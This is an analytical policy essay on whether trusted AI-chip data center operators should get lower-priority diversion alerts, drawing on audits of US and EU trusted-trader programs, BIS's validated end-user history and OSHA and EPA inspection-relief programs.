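How much an American headquarters justifies an alert discount depends on how much diversion comes from a company's owners and managers. Suppose unvetted operators lose 10 chips per million chip-weeks, as in the earlier example, and that managers are responsible for eight of these while employees, contractors or tenants steal the other two. If an American headquarters prevented all the diversion by managers but none of the other thefts, the rate would fall to two. The square-root rule from airport screening would then justify checking each of the company's chips a little under half as often, but not the tenfold reduction that fit the hypothetical vetted fleet.

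No one has published the real proportions. Officials could begin to estimate them by recording who took the chips in each confirmed diversion and whether that person's employer had an American parent company.

The systems for tracking chips also all give American companies lighter treatment. Nvidia's monitoring requirement leaves out the big American cloud companies, and the Chip Security Act might let them certify their own fleets. A large American fleet in Malaysia could therefore have no license conditions or compulsory location signals, with only the company's own periodic statement to show where its chips are. Each exemption may be reasonable if another check remains, but together they could leave officials with almost no independent evidence about some of the largest fleets in the region.

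### Objections from competitors

Foreign operators can complain that a Malaysian company and an American one may run identical data centers on the same street and be treated very differently. The Malaysian company has to wait for a license, and its customers may not be willing to wait. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the region's data center industry as booming, so a company could lose important contracts over a delay of even a few months. Even Gayed, who approves of the rule, says it explicitly favors American companies over foreign competitors.

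Treating American and foreign operators differently might be justified if it reduced smuggling. But an honest Malaysian operator can't qualify for the exemption by improving its security, so the exclusion gives it no reason to improve and instead gives it a reason to rent its building to an American cloud company, whose chips can arrive without a license. American companies would get more business, but the same local staff would still guard the building.

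BIS's practical answer to this complaint is that it has few officials to review licenses, and applications from the largest American companies would take up time that they could spend on unknown resellers. A headquarters test is also quick and easy to apply, whereas the vetting that BIS designed in 2024 and 2025 would have taken months of work on both sides. These are good reasons to put American companies' applications in a faster queue, but weaker reasons to skip the site inspections and serial-number lists that would help with later alerts.

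Cotton's letter suggested that American and Malaysian officials might develop faster customs clearance for advanced chips that carry anti-diversion technology. This would treat competitors more equally, because American and Malaysian operators would both have to buy trackable chips to qualify. It would also give officials evidence of where the chips were, which they can't get from knowing where a company is headquartered.

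## What audits found in customs trusted-trader schemes

Customs agencies have offered trusted companies faster clearance for more than twenty years. Membership in C-TPAT, the US trusted-trader program, can lower the risk score of a company's shipments, which makes officers less likely to examine them. Giving a trusted operator's alerts lower priority would similarly make officials slower to open them.

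U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started C-TPAT in November 2001, mainly to stop terrorists from hiding weapons in cargo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed it at least five times since. By August 2025 the program had almost 11,000 members, including importers, trucking companies, customs brokers and foreign manufacturers, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026). Members accounted for more than half of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. CBP ran the program on $40.5 million a year, or about $3,700 per member.

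### Joining C-TPAT and losing its benefits

A company applies by sending CBP details of its business, an agreement to take part and a security profile, in which it assesses its own safeguards against CBP's standards. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) describes what happens next:

1. **Vetting.** A CBP specialist looks into the company's history of customs violations.
2. **Certification.** The specialist checks the profile for gaps, and CBP accepts or rejects the company within 90 days of receiving it. Benefits can begin at this point, before anyone has visited.
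3. **Validation.** Within about a year, a specialist visits to confirm that the safeguards exist. For an importer, this includes a visit to at least one foreign business partner, such as a factory.
4. **Revalidation.** The company updates its profile every year, and CBP repeats the validation at least once every four years.

Before a validation, the specialist sends the company an agenda and a checklist to help it prepare. This is reasonable for a discussion of physical security, such as fences and locks, but it would be a poor way to check whether chips were missing.

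The SAFE Port Act of 2006 gave the program a legal basis, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code. CBP may withdraw benefits "in whole or in part" from a member that stops meeting the requirements. It must suspend or expel a member that knowingly gives false information during validation, and may publish the member's name. Members have 90 days to appeal a loss of benefits and 30 days to appeal a penalty for false information. The Secretary of Homeland Security then has 180 days to decide.

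An alert tier could use similar rules, which allow for small penalties and treat false statements most harshly. Under the law, protections for members also may not limit CBP's power to act on national security, so an agency does not have to wait half a year for an appeal before it looks more closely at a suspicious member.

### What each tier does to the score

CBP's Automated Targeting System applies hundreds of rules to the data on arriving cargo and scores each shipment for risk. CBP's policy is to examine every high-risk shipment, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008). The SAFE Port Act created three tiers of trusted-trader membership, and each tier affects the score differently.

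| Tier | How a member earns it | What CBP may do to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background investigation and review of documents | Lower it by up to 20 percent of the high-risk threshold |
| 2 | Validation, including visits to foreign sites | Lower it, with no stated limit |
| 3 | Sustained practices that exceed the Tier 2 standard | Lower it further, with no stated limit |

If the high-risk threshold were 200 points (an invented figure), CBP could take up to 40 points off a Tier 1 member's shipment. The full reduction would lower a shipment scoring 230 to 190, so it would no longer be high-risk. A shipment scoring 300 would fall only to 260, and officers would still examine it.

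Parts of the 2008 audit describe the limit as 20 percent of the shipment's own score. That would take 60 points off the second shipment, and the discount would grow with the evidence against a shipment. The limit in the statute is more sensible because, under Bayes' rule, a good record divides the odds of wrongdoing by the same factor however strong the new evidence is. If each additional point multiplies the odds by a constant, dividing the odds by a fixed factor is the same as subtracting a fixed number of points.

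An alert tier could copy this limit. Until someone has counted an operator's chips, the operator's good reputation should lower an alert's score by only a few points, so that a strong alert still gets immediate attention. The weakness in the US law is that the limit ends after validation, which may be a single short visit.

CBP officers can also choose to examine any shipment, whatever its score. Officials who handle chip alerts would need the same freedom, since a ranking formula can't account for every tip or coincidence.

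### Authorized Economic Operators

Customs authorities that grant Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) status follow the SAFE Framework of Standards, which the World Customs Organization adopted in 2005.

In the European Union, an applicant for trusted-trader status needs a clean customs and tax record, good control over its records and goods, and sound finances. It can seek authorization for simpler customs procedures, for security, or for both. Authorization for simpler procedures also requires professional competence, while authorization for security requires secure premises, staff and business partners. In return, customs officers carry out fewer physical and documentary checks.

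The financial test is worth copying. The minimum requirements for C-TPAT in the U.S. Code don't include one.

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reviewed the scheme in its Special Report 13/2023. It was less critical than the American auditors have been. It judged the scheme solid but found that member states implemented it unevenly. This matters because an authorization from one member state is valid in all the others, so a company vetted by the least careful authority gets the same trust as the rest.

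In 2023 the European Commission proposed a new class of "Trust and Check" traders, who would give customs authorities continuous access to their electronic records. If officials tracking chips had similar access to a data center's repair tickets, they could see each ticket as staff created it, and the operator could not invent one after an alert without leaving a trace.

Customs authorities also accept each other's vetting through mutual recognition arrangements. CBP had 11 of these in 2016 and 19, covering 45 countries, by July 2025. When a foreign authority has already inspected a company, CBP can accept the result and skip its own visit.

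The partners include Singapore and Brazil, two of the five countries where BIS now sees a higher-than-normal risk of chip diversion. CBP can recognize them without contradicting BIS because it is checking whether someone could hide contraband in cargo bound for the United States, while BIS is concerned with whether chips will stay where they were delivered. An AEO certificate from Singapore is therefore little evidence that a data center there will keep its chips.

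### Trust before verification

For its first two years, C-TPAT gave benefits to companies as soon as they applied. In February 2004, CBP began reviewing companies' security profiles before granting benefits, according to GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005). Even then, it worked with companies that had weak profiles to correct the problems rather than rejecting them. Membership was therefore weak evidence of how secure a company had been when it applied.

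CBP had planned to validate every member within three years of certification. But membership grew from about 1,700 in January 2003 to more than 7,300 in November 2004, and by August 2004 CBP had hired only 40 specialists. CBP had validated 409 companies, about 10 percent of those certified.

The validations were undemanding. CBP and each company agreed in advance which safeguards to examine and which sites to visit. CBP had no minimum standard for a validation, and it discouraged specialists from using a set checklist because it didn't want to appear to be conducting an audit. CBP's files were in such poor condition that GAO could not tell whether staff had followed the official process in individual cases.

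CBP largely accepted the recommendations but objected to the emphasis on validation, saying that C-TPAT was a voluntary partnership and only one of several layers of security. These layers are not independent, however, because membership lowers the score used to decide whether officers examine a container. An undeserved membership therefore weakens the next layer as well. Chip tracking would have the same problem if a careless audit led officials to read an operator's alerts later.

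By the end of 2007, CBP had validated 79 percent of certified members, a large improvement. For the 2008 audit, GAO reviewed records of 419 validations, studied 25 of them closely and interviewed 11 specialists. The 25 were not a random sample, so they can't show how common each problem was. But some of the problems came from the design of the process and affected everyone.

An electronic questionnaire of between 250 and more than 900 lines recorded "no" for any question that a specialist left blank. Managers could not tell whether a company lacked a safeguard, the question didn't apply, or the specialist had skipped the question. An inspector's form for counting chips would need to distinguish "missing" from "not checked" for the same reason.

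Site visits lasted 4 to 12 hours. Specialists asked questions, toured the site and read its procedures, but they did not test whether the safeguards worked, because CBP considered that impractical. Some members had their own test results from internal or outside audits, but CBP did not require specialists to use them, and the 11 specialists the auditors interviewed did not. CBP also had no systematic way to check whether companies had made the improvements it asked for.

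China did not allow CBP staff to validate supply chains there. In 2007 CBP tried using private inspectors instead, paid for by the members. Of 304 eligible importers, 14 expressed interest and one went through with it. Companies disliked the cost and did not want to share business information with a third party. They could decline and still keep their basic benefits.

This is a warning for chip exports, because few operators will volunteer for an inspection if they can keep a lower alert priority without one. Officials should get both the operator and its government to agree to inspections before the chips arrive, and should not lower the priority of the operator's alerts if either refuses.

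### Nobody knew how often officers examined members' cargo

CBP told companies that membership would greatly reduce examinations. Its 2014 guide to the program's benefits said that security examinations were about 3.5 times less likely for Tier 2 members than for nonmembers, and 9 times less likely for Tier 3 members. A budget document said that importers in the program were 4 to 6 times less likely to face a security or compliance examination.

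The auditors analyzed CBP's data for fiscal years 2011 to 2015 and found that members did not always have lower examination rates or shorter processing times than nonmembers, and that Tier 2 members did not always do better than Tier 1 members. These results surprised the program's managers, who looked into them and found apparent errors in the data or the formulas, including errors in the number of examinations on the southwest border.

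The auditors concluded that the data were too unreliable to show what benefits members had received. CBP had probably been relying on these data since 2012. The official claims may have been wrong, or members may have received the promised benefits without the data showing it.

After an update in August 2015, a second computer system sometimes changed the dates on which members had been certified, so specialists could not easily see whose review was due. To plan the next year's visits, each specialist had to go through the records of about 80 to 100 companies by hand.

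CBP agreed to fix the data, and by March 2019 it had corrected the accounts of members whose status was wrong in the system. GAO closed the recommendation. But the 2026 audit contains no new examination rates, so there is still no reliable public figure for how much less often officers examine members' cargo.

An agency with an alert tier could avoid this by logging every alert from the first day. The log would record the operator's tier, the alert's priority with and without the discount, when an official opened it, and what the official found. Without these records, the agency could not tell whether it was reading trusted operators' alerts a day late or not at all.

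### After a member's cargo is seized

The 2026 audit examined how CBP responded when C-TPAT members were involved in security incidents. CBP recorded about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, mostly seizures of counterfeit goods, drugs and other prohibited items. C-TPAT members were involved in about 2,200 of them, or 1 percent. These 2,200 incidents involved 480 members, about 4 percent of all members, and 160 of the 480 had more than one incident.

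Under CBP's guidance, staff were supposed to analyze every incident involving a member, decide who was at fault and consider suspension. Over the five years, they completed 35 such analyses, fewer than one for every 60 incidents. Officials said that they ordered an analysis only when other information suggested it was needed, and that the guidance was out of date.

According to the records, CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members (35 percent). The true figure may well be lower, because many of the records appear to be duplicates, and GAO judged the data unreliable. Officials said they usually try to help a member fix its security before punishing it.

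In the earlier example of an operator with a 5 percent chance of being caught, trusted status had to be worth more than $395 million to deter diversion if officials were certain to withdraw it. If they withdrew it only 35 percent of the time, it would have to be worth more than $1.1 billion. The comparison is rough because many of the 480 members may have been blameless, since a trucking company can carry drugs that someone else hid in the load.

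CBP was slow to act against one air carrier. In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication linked to the carrier, and CBP noted without explanation that it would not analyze the incident. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated the carrier in April 2024, and the carrier had another incident the same day. By the end of September 2024, it had been involved in 76 more, with no further penalty on record.

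These numbers should be read with some caution, because a large airline carries parcels for thousands of customers and can't open them all. Around 2024 CBP also started logging seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl and of goods with minor trademark violations, which helped push members' recorded incidents up fourfold in a year. Even so, CBP should have been able to explain why it reinstated the carrier and why it then did nothing.

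CBP had also never estimated how much staff time it would need for incidents involving members. Officials told the auditors that this was partly because they did not expect any such incidents. A serious risk in any trusted tier is that the agency will assume trusted companies cause no incidents and so assign no staff to handle them.

The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, accepted all six of the audit's recommendations, and by May 2026 GAO had closed them all as implemented. CBP now plans to check a random sample of incident records every quarter. It has a table matching incident types to penalties, and its 2027 work plan includes time for investigating members.

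These changes are sensible, but so far the only evidence for them is plans and procedures. Auditors asked CBP in 2005 and 2008 to measure whether C-TPAT improved security. CBP accepted the advice, and the 2017 audit recorded the 2008 recommendations as implemented, but the 2026 audit found no current plan with measures of results. It said proper measures might show that members' security had not improved, in which case CBP should not be lowering their risk scores.

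### Why a low seizure rate proves little

The consultancy CT Strategies wrote that members' 1 percent share of incidents supports the program's aim of classifying them as lower-risk. Members bring in about half of imports by value, so a simple calculation suggests that they have about one-hundredth as many incidents per dollar of goods as non-members.

Much of that gap comes from what the figures count. Express delivery services, which carry huge numbers of small parcels worth far less than a container of electronics, accounted for 81 percent of all incidents. If none of the members' incidents involved express deliveries, members' share of the remaining incidents would be about 5 percent. The members' count also leaves out incidents that field offices found or that members reported themselves.

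A deeper problem is that officers can seize only what they find, and C-TPAT is designed to have them examine members' cargo less often. Suppose that members and nonmembers each send 100,000 shipments and smuggle equally often. Officers choose shipments at random within each group, examine nonmembers nine times as often, and find any contraband in the shipments they examine. They would then find contraband in about nine times as many nonmember shipments as member shipments, even though the two groups smuggle at the same rate.

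| | Members | Nonmembers |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Shipments with contraband | 100 | 100 |
| Shipments examined | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Seizures | 1 | 9 |

Members appear to be nine times safer, although the groups do not differ. If CBP used this result to justify examining members even less often, their record would look better still.

Dividing seizures by examinations solves the problem in this example, since both groups have one seizure per 1,000 examinations. It doesn't work with real data, because officers choose most shipments for a reason. If they examine members' cargo only after a strong tip, they will find contraband in a large share of those examinations. The bias can therefore make members look either safer or, as in this case, more dangerous than they are. Outsiders could not make even this simple correction, because CBP's data on examination rates were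 unreliable.

Random examinations avoid this. CBP officials said in 2005 that all shipments, including members', remained subject to them. If officers pick shipments regardless of suspicion, the share found with contraband is a fair estimate for the whole group. Officers can examine members' and nonmembers' shipments at different rates. If they randomly examine one member shipment in 1,000 and one nonmember shipment in 100, each member shipment found with contraband represents about 1,000 such shipments, and each nonmember shipment about 100.

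Smuggling is so rare that officers would need an enormous number of random examinations to show that members are safer than nonmembers. Suppose that one nonmember shipment in 1,000 contains contraband, and that members' shipments are half as likely to contain it. After 10,000 random examinations in each group, officers would expect to find 10 cases among nonmembers and 5 among members, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 in each group, they would expect 100 and 50, which would be convincing.

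The 2026 audit does not separate seizures in random examinations from other seizures, so it can't show whether members are safer. Members may well be safer, since companies that care about security are probably more likely to join and the vetting almost certainly excludes some bad ones.

Even good evidence that C-TPAT members were safer would not prove that the program made them safer, because they might have been just as careful without it. Whether the program caused the difference doesn't matter to an official ranking alerts, who needs to know only which operators are safer, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether a trusted tier is worth its cost.

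### From containers to data centers

A container usually passes through US customs once, so if officers release it unexamined, they have probably lost their best chance to find what is inside. If a chip alert stays open, officials who skip it can return to it later. In this respect, giving alerts from vetted data centers lower priority is less dangerous than lowering a trusted trader's risk score at customs.

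Trust in a data center operator has to last much longer than trust in an importer. An importer's safeguards need to protect a shipment for a few weeks, while an operator must account for the same chips for years, during which its owners, staff and finances may all change. A visit every four years, the legal minimum for C-TPAT, would be far too infrequent for data center operators.

Risk is much easier to measure with chips than with contraband. Customs officers don't know how much contraband there is, so they can never be sure how much they have missed. Officials tracking chips can start from a list of what each operator received, so surprise counts at vetted and unvetted operators would show whether the vetted ones lose fewer chips.

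Automatic location checks also remove part of the selection bias. A system that pings every chip produces alerts from both trusted and unvetted fleets, so bias enters only when officials choose which alerts to investigate. This advantage disappears if trusted operators can certify their own fleets instead of answering pings. The agency would then, like CBP, have few reported problems because it rarely checked for them.

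Chips are harder to access than imported cargo. A CBP officer can open a container in an American port without asking the importer, but an inspector checking a chip in someone else's building in a foreign country, such as Malaysia, needs cooperation from people who may have something to hide.

A trusted tier for data centers could be much smaller than C-TPAT. BIS expected only ten applications when it designed its own vetting program in 2024. A team overseeing a few dozen operators could visit each one several times a year and investigate every confirmed loss, which CBP could not do for C-TPAT's 11,000 members.

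Customs experience also suggests that trusted status can have commercial value beyond lighter checks. In a survey that CBP commissioned in 2007, more than half of the responding members that were not importers said they had joined because their business partners required it. If large cloud customers made the same demand of data centers, an operator that lost trusted status could lose those customers as well as the lower priority given to its alerts.

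The 2005 audit cites research for the US Department of Transportation which found that importers that owned and ran their entire supply chain had fewer security breaches than those that relied on other companies. This supports lowering the priority of alerts further for an operator that owns its chips and employs its own guards and technicians than for one that rents space to tenants with their own servers.

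Before admitting its first operator, an agency should also decide how it will respond if an operator loses chips. It needs written rules for which events end the lower priority given to an operator's alerts and who can restore it, and enough investigators to enforce those rules. CBP now has similar rules for its members, but took more than twenty years to adopt them.

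## Cases in which trusted status failed or was withdrawn

BIS started its own program for trusted companies abroad, the validated end-user (VEU) program, in 2007, long before the data center rules. It began with factories in China that wanted American equipment and materials. Several prominent members have since left or lost their status. BIS did not publicly accuse any company in the cases below of diverting goods received under the program.

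### The first five companies

In October 2007 BIS approved the Chinese operations of two American chip industry companies, Applied Materials and National Semiconductor, for validated end-user (VEU) status. It also approved two chipmakers, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, and an aircraft parts maker, BHA Aerocomposite Parts. The five had received about 18 percent of licensed US exports to China in 2006, worth $54.3 million, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status*.

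GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) describes how the Commerce Department vetted the companies. Staff checked each company's ownership and compliance record, considered whether the items suited its business, and asked the intelligence agencies about it. Nobody visited the factories before approval, because officials on the review committee felt they already knew the companies from their many license applications.

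That history was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company could build up a long record of approved licenses without anyone looking at its equipment. From 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for semiconductor equipment and materials going to China, and 62 percent of them called for a check after shipment. But China restricted such checks, and GAO found that they remained limited even after the two governments agreed in 2004 to allow more. The five companies accounted for 150 licenses between 2002 and 2006, and officials had probably checked far fewer than that. Even if they had checked all 150 and found nothing wrong, the violation rate could still have been as high as 2 percent by the rule of three.

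*In China We Trust?* (2008), by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, argued that two of the five, Hua Hong NEC and BHA, should not have qualified. China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned conglomerate that makes military equipment, controlled Hua Hong NEC through a chain of companies. The US Justice Department had called another of the conglomerate's subsidiaries a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army", and the State Department had sanctioned a third in 2006 under a law against arms proliferation to Iran and Syria. BHA's owners included AVIC I, which built China's fighters and bombers.

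The group worried that an approved factory could order more than it needed and pass the surplus to a sister company. Officials might not notice for a long time, because exporters reported their shipments only once a year. The group also thought that the only penalty might be losing VEU status, which it did not consider a meaningful one.

It had no evidence that either company had diverted anything. Commerce's vetting covered ownership, so officials presumably knew about these links and accepted the risk. BHA also had two American owners, Boeing and Hexcel, that were subject to US courts, although both had recently paid fines over exports to China.

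The criticism is still useful for ranking alerts, because an operator whose sister companies want chips for military work has a ready buyer and an easy way to hide the transfer. Its alerts should keep full or nearly full priority, even if its own record is spotless.

### Fifteen months without agreed inspections

Every applicant promised to accept on-site reviews by US officials. In October 2007, the month of the first approvals, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Chinese companies could not host foreign governments for export control investigations without its permission. The companies therefore could not guarantee the reviews they had promised.

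The US Commerce Department tried to use its 2004 agreement with China on visits to check licensed exports. That agreement required companies to get a statement from the Chinese government about their shipments, the kind of paperwork that validated end-user (VEU) status was meant to spare them. Commerce asked to review one company, but the two governments postponed the visit while they negotiated new terms.

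Even with China's permission, it was unclear how a review would work. In April 2008, Commerce circulated draft procedures for choosing which companies to visit, but the departments had not agreed on them by September. Commerce's export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for conducting the visits.

GAO recommended suspending the program until both problems were fixed. Commerce disagreed, saying that the 2004 agreement was adequate and that officials had to tailor each review to the company. The Washington Times (2008) reported in December that BIS had drafted a regulation to suspend the program. According to Export Law Blog, BIS disputed the article, saying it had been able to check sites in China and was only formalizing the procedures.

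A month later, BIS announced that it had reached an agreement with China (*BIS Announces Full Implementation of the Validated End-User Program for China*, 2009). Commerce officials told GAO that they had begun on-site reviews, and GAO closed both recommendations as implemented.

The criticism led to a remedy fairly quickly, but for 15 months the program had depended on reviews that China could block. Outsiders still can't judge the remedy because the agreement is classified, and GAO's follow-up does not give the number of visits or their results.

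The program was also little used at first. Three companies were approved to receive chipmaking equipment or materials under it, but by June 2008 only one had received any. About 94 percent of the American chipmaking equipment exported to China since the first approvals went under ordinary licenses. With so little use, the status couldn't do much to keep companies honest. One company was updating its administrative systems, another blamed a downturn in its industry, and some suppliers preferred their existing licenses to the new Chinese paperwork.

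Commerce expected that fewer applications from trusted companies would leave its staff more time for unfamiliar ones. People would make the same argument for lowering the priority of trusted operators' alerts. But the director of Commerce's Office of Technology Evaluation told GAO that license applications were increasing every year, so the program might only let staff keep up with their existing work. An agency that adopts an alert tier should decide beforehand which investigations will get the hours it saves, and check later that those investigations received them.

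### SMIC, from trusted company to blacklist

BIS approved SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in 2007 as a company engaged only in civilian work. In December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The dates in between make SMIC a much less clear example of misplaced trust than those two decisions alone would.

BIS changed SMIC's status several times. It once removed a single factory, Cension, citing "a material change at SMIC", and said that neither company had done anything prohibited. In 2014, *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* added another SMIC facility to the authorization.

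SMIC left the program on December 5, 2016. In *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS said that it was acting at the company's request and "not in response to activities of concern", but did not say why SMIC wanted to leave.

Almost four years passed before the United States publicly treated SMIC as a threat. On September 25, 2020, BIS sent letters telling certain exporters that the rules for military end users required them to get licenses to supply SMIC, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce adds seventy seven parties to export blacklist*. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on December 18. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), it cited China's policy of combining civilian and military technology, and "evidence of activities between SMIC and entities of concern" in the military industry. It did not publish the evidence or mention SMIC's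 years as a VEU.

BIS therefore did not catch SMIC cheating as a trusted company and expel it. The reversal has at least three possible explanations, and the public record doesn't show which is right. SMIC may have had military customers all along, which would mean that the vetting failed. It may have acquired them after 2016, which would mean that a correct judgment went out of date. Or the US government may have become stricter about ties it had once tolerated, in which case the company may not have changed at all.

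Officials can put a company on the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it poses a significant risk, so a listing doesn't prove wrongdoing. SMIC's listing also didn't cut it off completely. BIS expected to refuse licenses for items needed only to make the most advanced chips, but said it would consider other applications case by case.

For an alert tier, the removal of Cension may be the better example to follow. Officials ended the status of one site because the facts behind it had changed, without having to prove misconduct or punish the rest of the company. Likewise, when a data center operator sells a building or hires a new contractor to run it, alerts from that site should return to normal priority until officials have reviewed the site again.

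### Three removals without an explanation

Hua Hong NEC, whose parent had worried the Wisconsin Project, later merged with another VEU, Grace Semiconductor. BIS added the merged company, HHGrace, to the VEU list, according to Visual Compliance's *Addition removals and revisions to the list of validated end users*. Trusted status therefore carried over to a new company, though officials may have reviewed that company before adding it.

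BIS withdrew trusted status from HHGrace in December 2024, nearly 17 years after the Wisconsin Project's report, along with the chipmaker CSMC and the equipment maker AMEC. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives no reasons, except to note that AMEC had itself asked to leave. The removals took effect immediately, with a month's grace for goods already in transit.

BIS was tightening its controls on the whole Chinese chip industry that day and may have decided that no Chinese-owned chip company should have trusted status, so the withdrawal was not necessarily an admission that the Wisconsin Project had been right about Hua Hong NEC. In the same rule, BIS added 140 other organizations to the Entity List but not HHGrace, CSMC or AMEC, so these three companies lost their privileges without being blacklisted. An alert tier would need a similarly modest step.

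If BIS removed a company for poor records or a suspicious customer, however, the remaining VEUs could not learn from it because BIS did not publish the reason. An agency can protect confidential details and still publish a general reason, such as "change of ownership" or "failed inventory".

### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC lose their status

The most valuable VEU authorizations belonged to foreign chipmakers with large factories in China. On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it was withdrawing these authorizations from the Chinese plants of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. The order also named Intel's former plant in Dalian, which SK Hynix had acquired earlier that year, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. Taiwan's TSMC also lost the authorization for its Nanjing plant. All these plants would need licenses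 for American equipment after December 31, 2025.

In a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the program a "Biden-era loophole" that put American companies at a disadvantage, since no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. The term "Biden-era" is partly misleading. The Biden administration expanded the program in 2023, but it began under President George W. Bush, and Samsung's Chinese plant was already a member by 2014.

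BIS alleged no violation in the press release. The formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), doesn't mention one either, and records only that the review committee "determined to remove" the plants. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) complained in a published statement that the United States had turned export controls into a tool. China is an interested party, but BIS's own explanation was about competition, so the complaint has some merit. The withdrawal was a change of policy, so it can't be used to judge whether the three companies had kept their promises.

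| Company | Status ended | Reason BIS gave | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | December 2016 | The company's request | Not applicable |
| HHGrace and CSMC | December 2024 | None | None, except for goods in transit |
| AMEC | December 2024 | None, but it had asked to leave | None, except for goods in transit |
| Samsung and SK Hynix plants | December 2025 | Unfair advantage over US competitors | 120 days |

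BIS reduced the effect of the change from the start by giving the companies 120 days to apply for licenses. It also said it intended to approve what they needed to run their existing factories, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Before the deadline, the US government approved shipments to Samsung and SK Hynix for all of 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC also received an annual license, which it said "ensures uninterrupted fab operations", according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

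The ban on upgrades may not have worked. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that by August 2026 both companies were spending more on equipment to upgrade their production lines in China. In October Samsung confirmed the upgrades and said it was working closely with Washington, according to Коммерсантъ's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). The companies may be relying on equipment that needs no American license, or BIS may have allowed more than it said it would.

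SK Hynix has had a harder time getting permission to expand in Dalian. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two factories in upstate New York, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). In December 2026 Solidigm gave up its option on the land while the Dalian approvals were still stalled. Ma (2026), in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, blames the export controls. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion. However, its facts come from Reuters, and New York's governor also blamed the US administration. Solidigm says it is still considering sites around the world.

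### What a policy withdrawal does to the threat

Withdrawing status from companies that have done nothing wrong makes it a weaker reward for good behavior. The status in the earlier example is worth $40 million a year, or $400 million at a 10 percent discount rate to a company that expects to keep it forever. If the company instead thinks there is a 20 percent chance each year that a new policy will end the program, the status is worth only about $133 million at the same discount rate ($40 million divided by 0.30). This reduces the government's deterrent by two-thirds, even though inspections have not changed.

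The annual licenses further weaken the incentive to comply. If honest companies can lose their status anyway, and those that lose it can still get most of what they need through licenses, a company may be only slightly better off complying than getting caught breaking the rules. Officials could still add a violator to the Entity List, but they would hesitate to do this to a factory that supplies much of the world's memory chips.

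There is a reasonable case for what BIS did. An annual license gives officials a regular opportunity to ask questions and change the conditions, whereas VEU status continued until somebody ended it. Treating competitors equally is also a legitimate aim. But annual licenses create more work. BIS expected the withdrawals from the Samsung and SK Hynix plants to produce another 1,000 license applications a year, and its estimate of 495 hours covers only the time companies spend on them, not the time officials spend reading them.

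A government can avoid much of the damage by keeping withdrawals for policy reasons separate from withdrawals for misconduct. If it ends a trusted tier for policy reasons, it can announce that, give every member the same notice and state that their records remain good. If it withdraws a company's status for misconduct, it should say so and make sure the company ends up visibly worse off than an honest one whose status expired.

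BIS narrowed another kind of trusted status in November 2026, this time because of what the trusted companies' customers might do. It had let approved chip-packaging companies use a faster route for handling chips designed in third countries. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS aimed to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in those countries. An honest packaging company might have handled an order from a shell company without knowing who was behind it.

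### Two American programs with fewer inspections

Two domestic programs came closer to an alert discount than the VEU program did, because they offered good performers fewer routine inspections.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. Workplaces with good safety systems can join, and OSHA then takes them off its routine inspection lists. It still investigates deaths, serious accidents and formal complaints from workers. Membership more than doubled, from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

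GAO reported in 2009 that some sites had kept their membership after workers died there. OSHA's regional offices were supposed to review a site's safety after a death and decide whether it should stay a member. But OSHA did not require the offices to record what they had done, so its headquarters could not tell whether the reviews had taken place.

OSHA has defended the program by pointing out that members' injury rates are, on average, about half those of their industries. This is good evidence that many members are safe places to work, but it doesn't show that membership made them safer, because a low injury rate is a condition of joining. OSHA also paid consultants to evaluate the program, but GAO judged their study unreliable because of its design and low response rates. Automatic expulsion after a death would be too harsh, because a death can happen at a well-run factory. But someone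 should have to decide whether the member stays and write down the reasons, and the same is true when a trusted data center loses a rack of chips.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the Performance Track program in 2000. Members promised environmental improvements beyond what the law required, and the agency made them a low priority for routine inspections. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general found that only two of 30 sampled members had met all their commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer criticized members' pollution records in 2008, and a new administrator, Lisa Jackson, closed the program in March 2009.

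Its defenders could fairly answer that a company that promises more than the law requires, and achieves most of it, has done better than one that promised nothing. But the EPA also used membership to decide whom to inspect, so it needed to know whether members broke the law less often. *Performance Track's Postmortem*, a 2014 study by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, concluded that the evidence did not support the EPA's claim that members were top environmental performers.

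For the same reason, ambitious promises are a poor basis for giving an operator's alerts lower priority. An operator might sincerely pledge to install the best security in the industry without being any better at keeping track of its chips.

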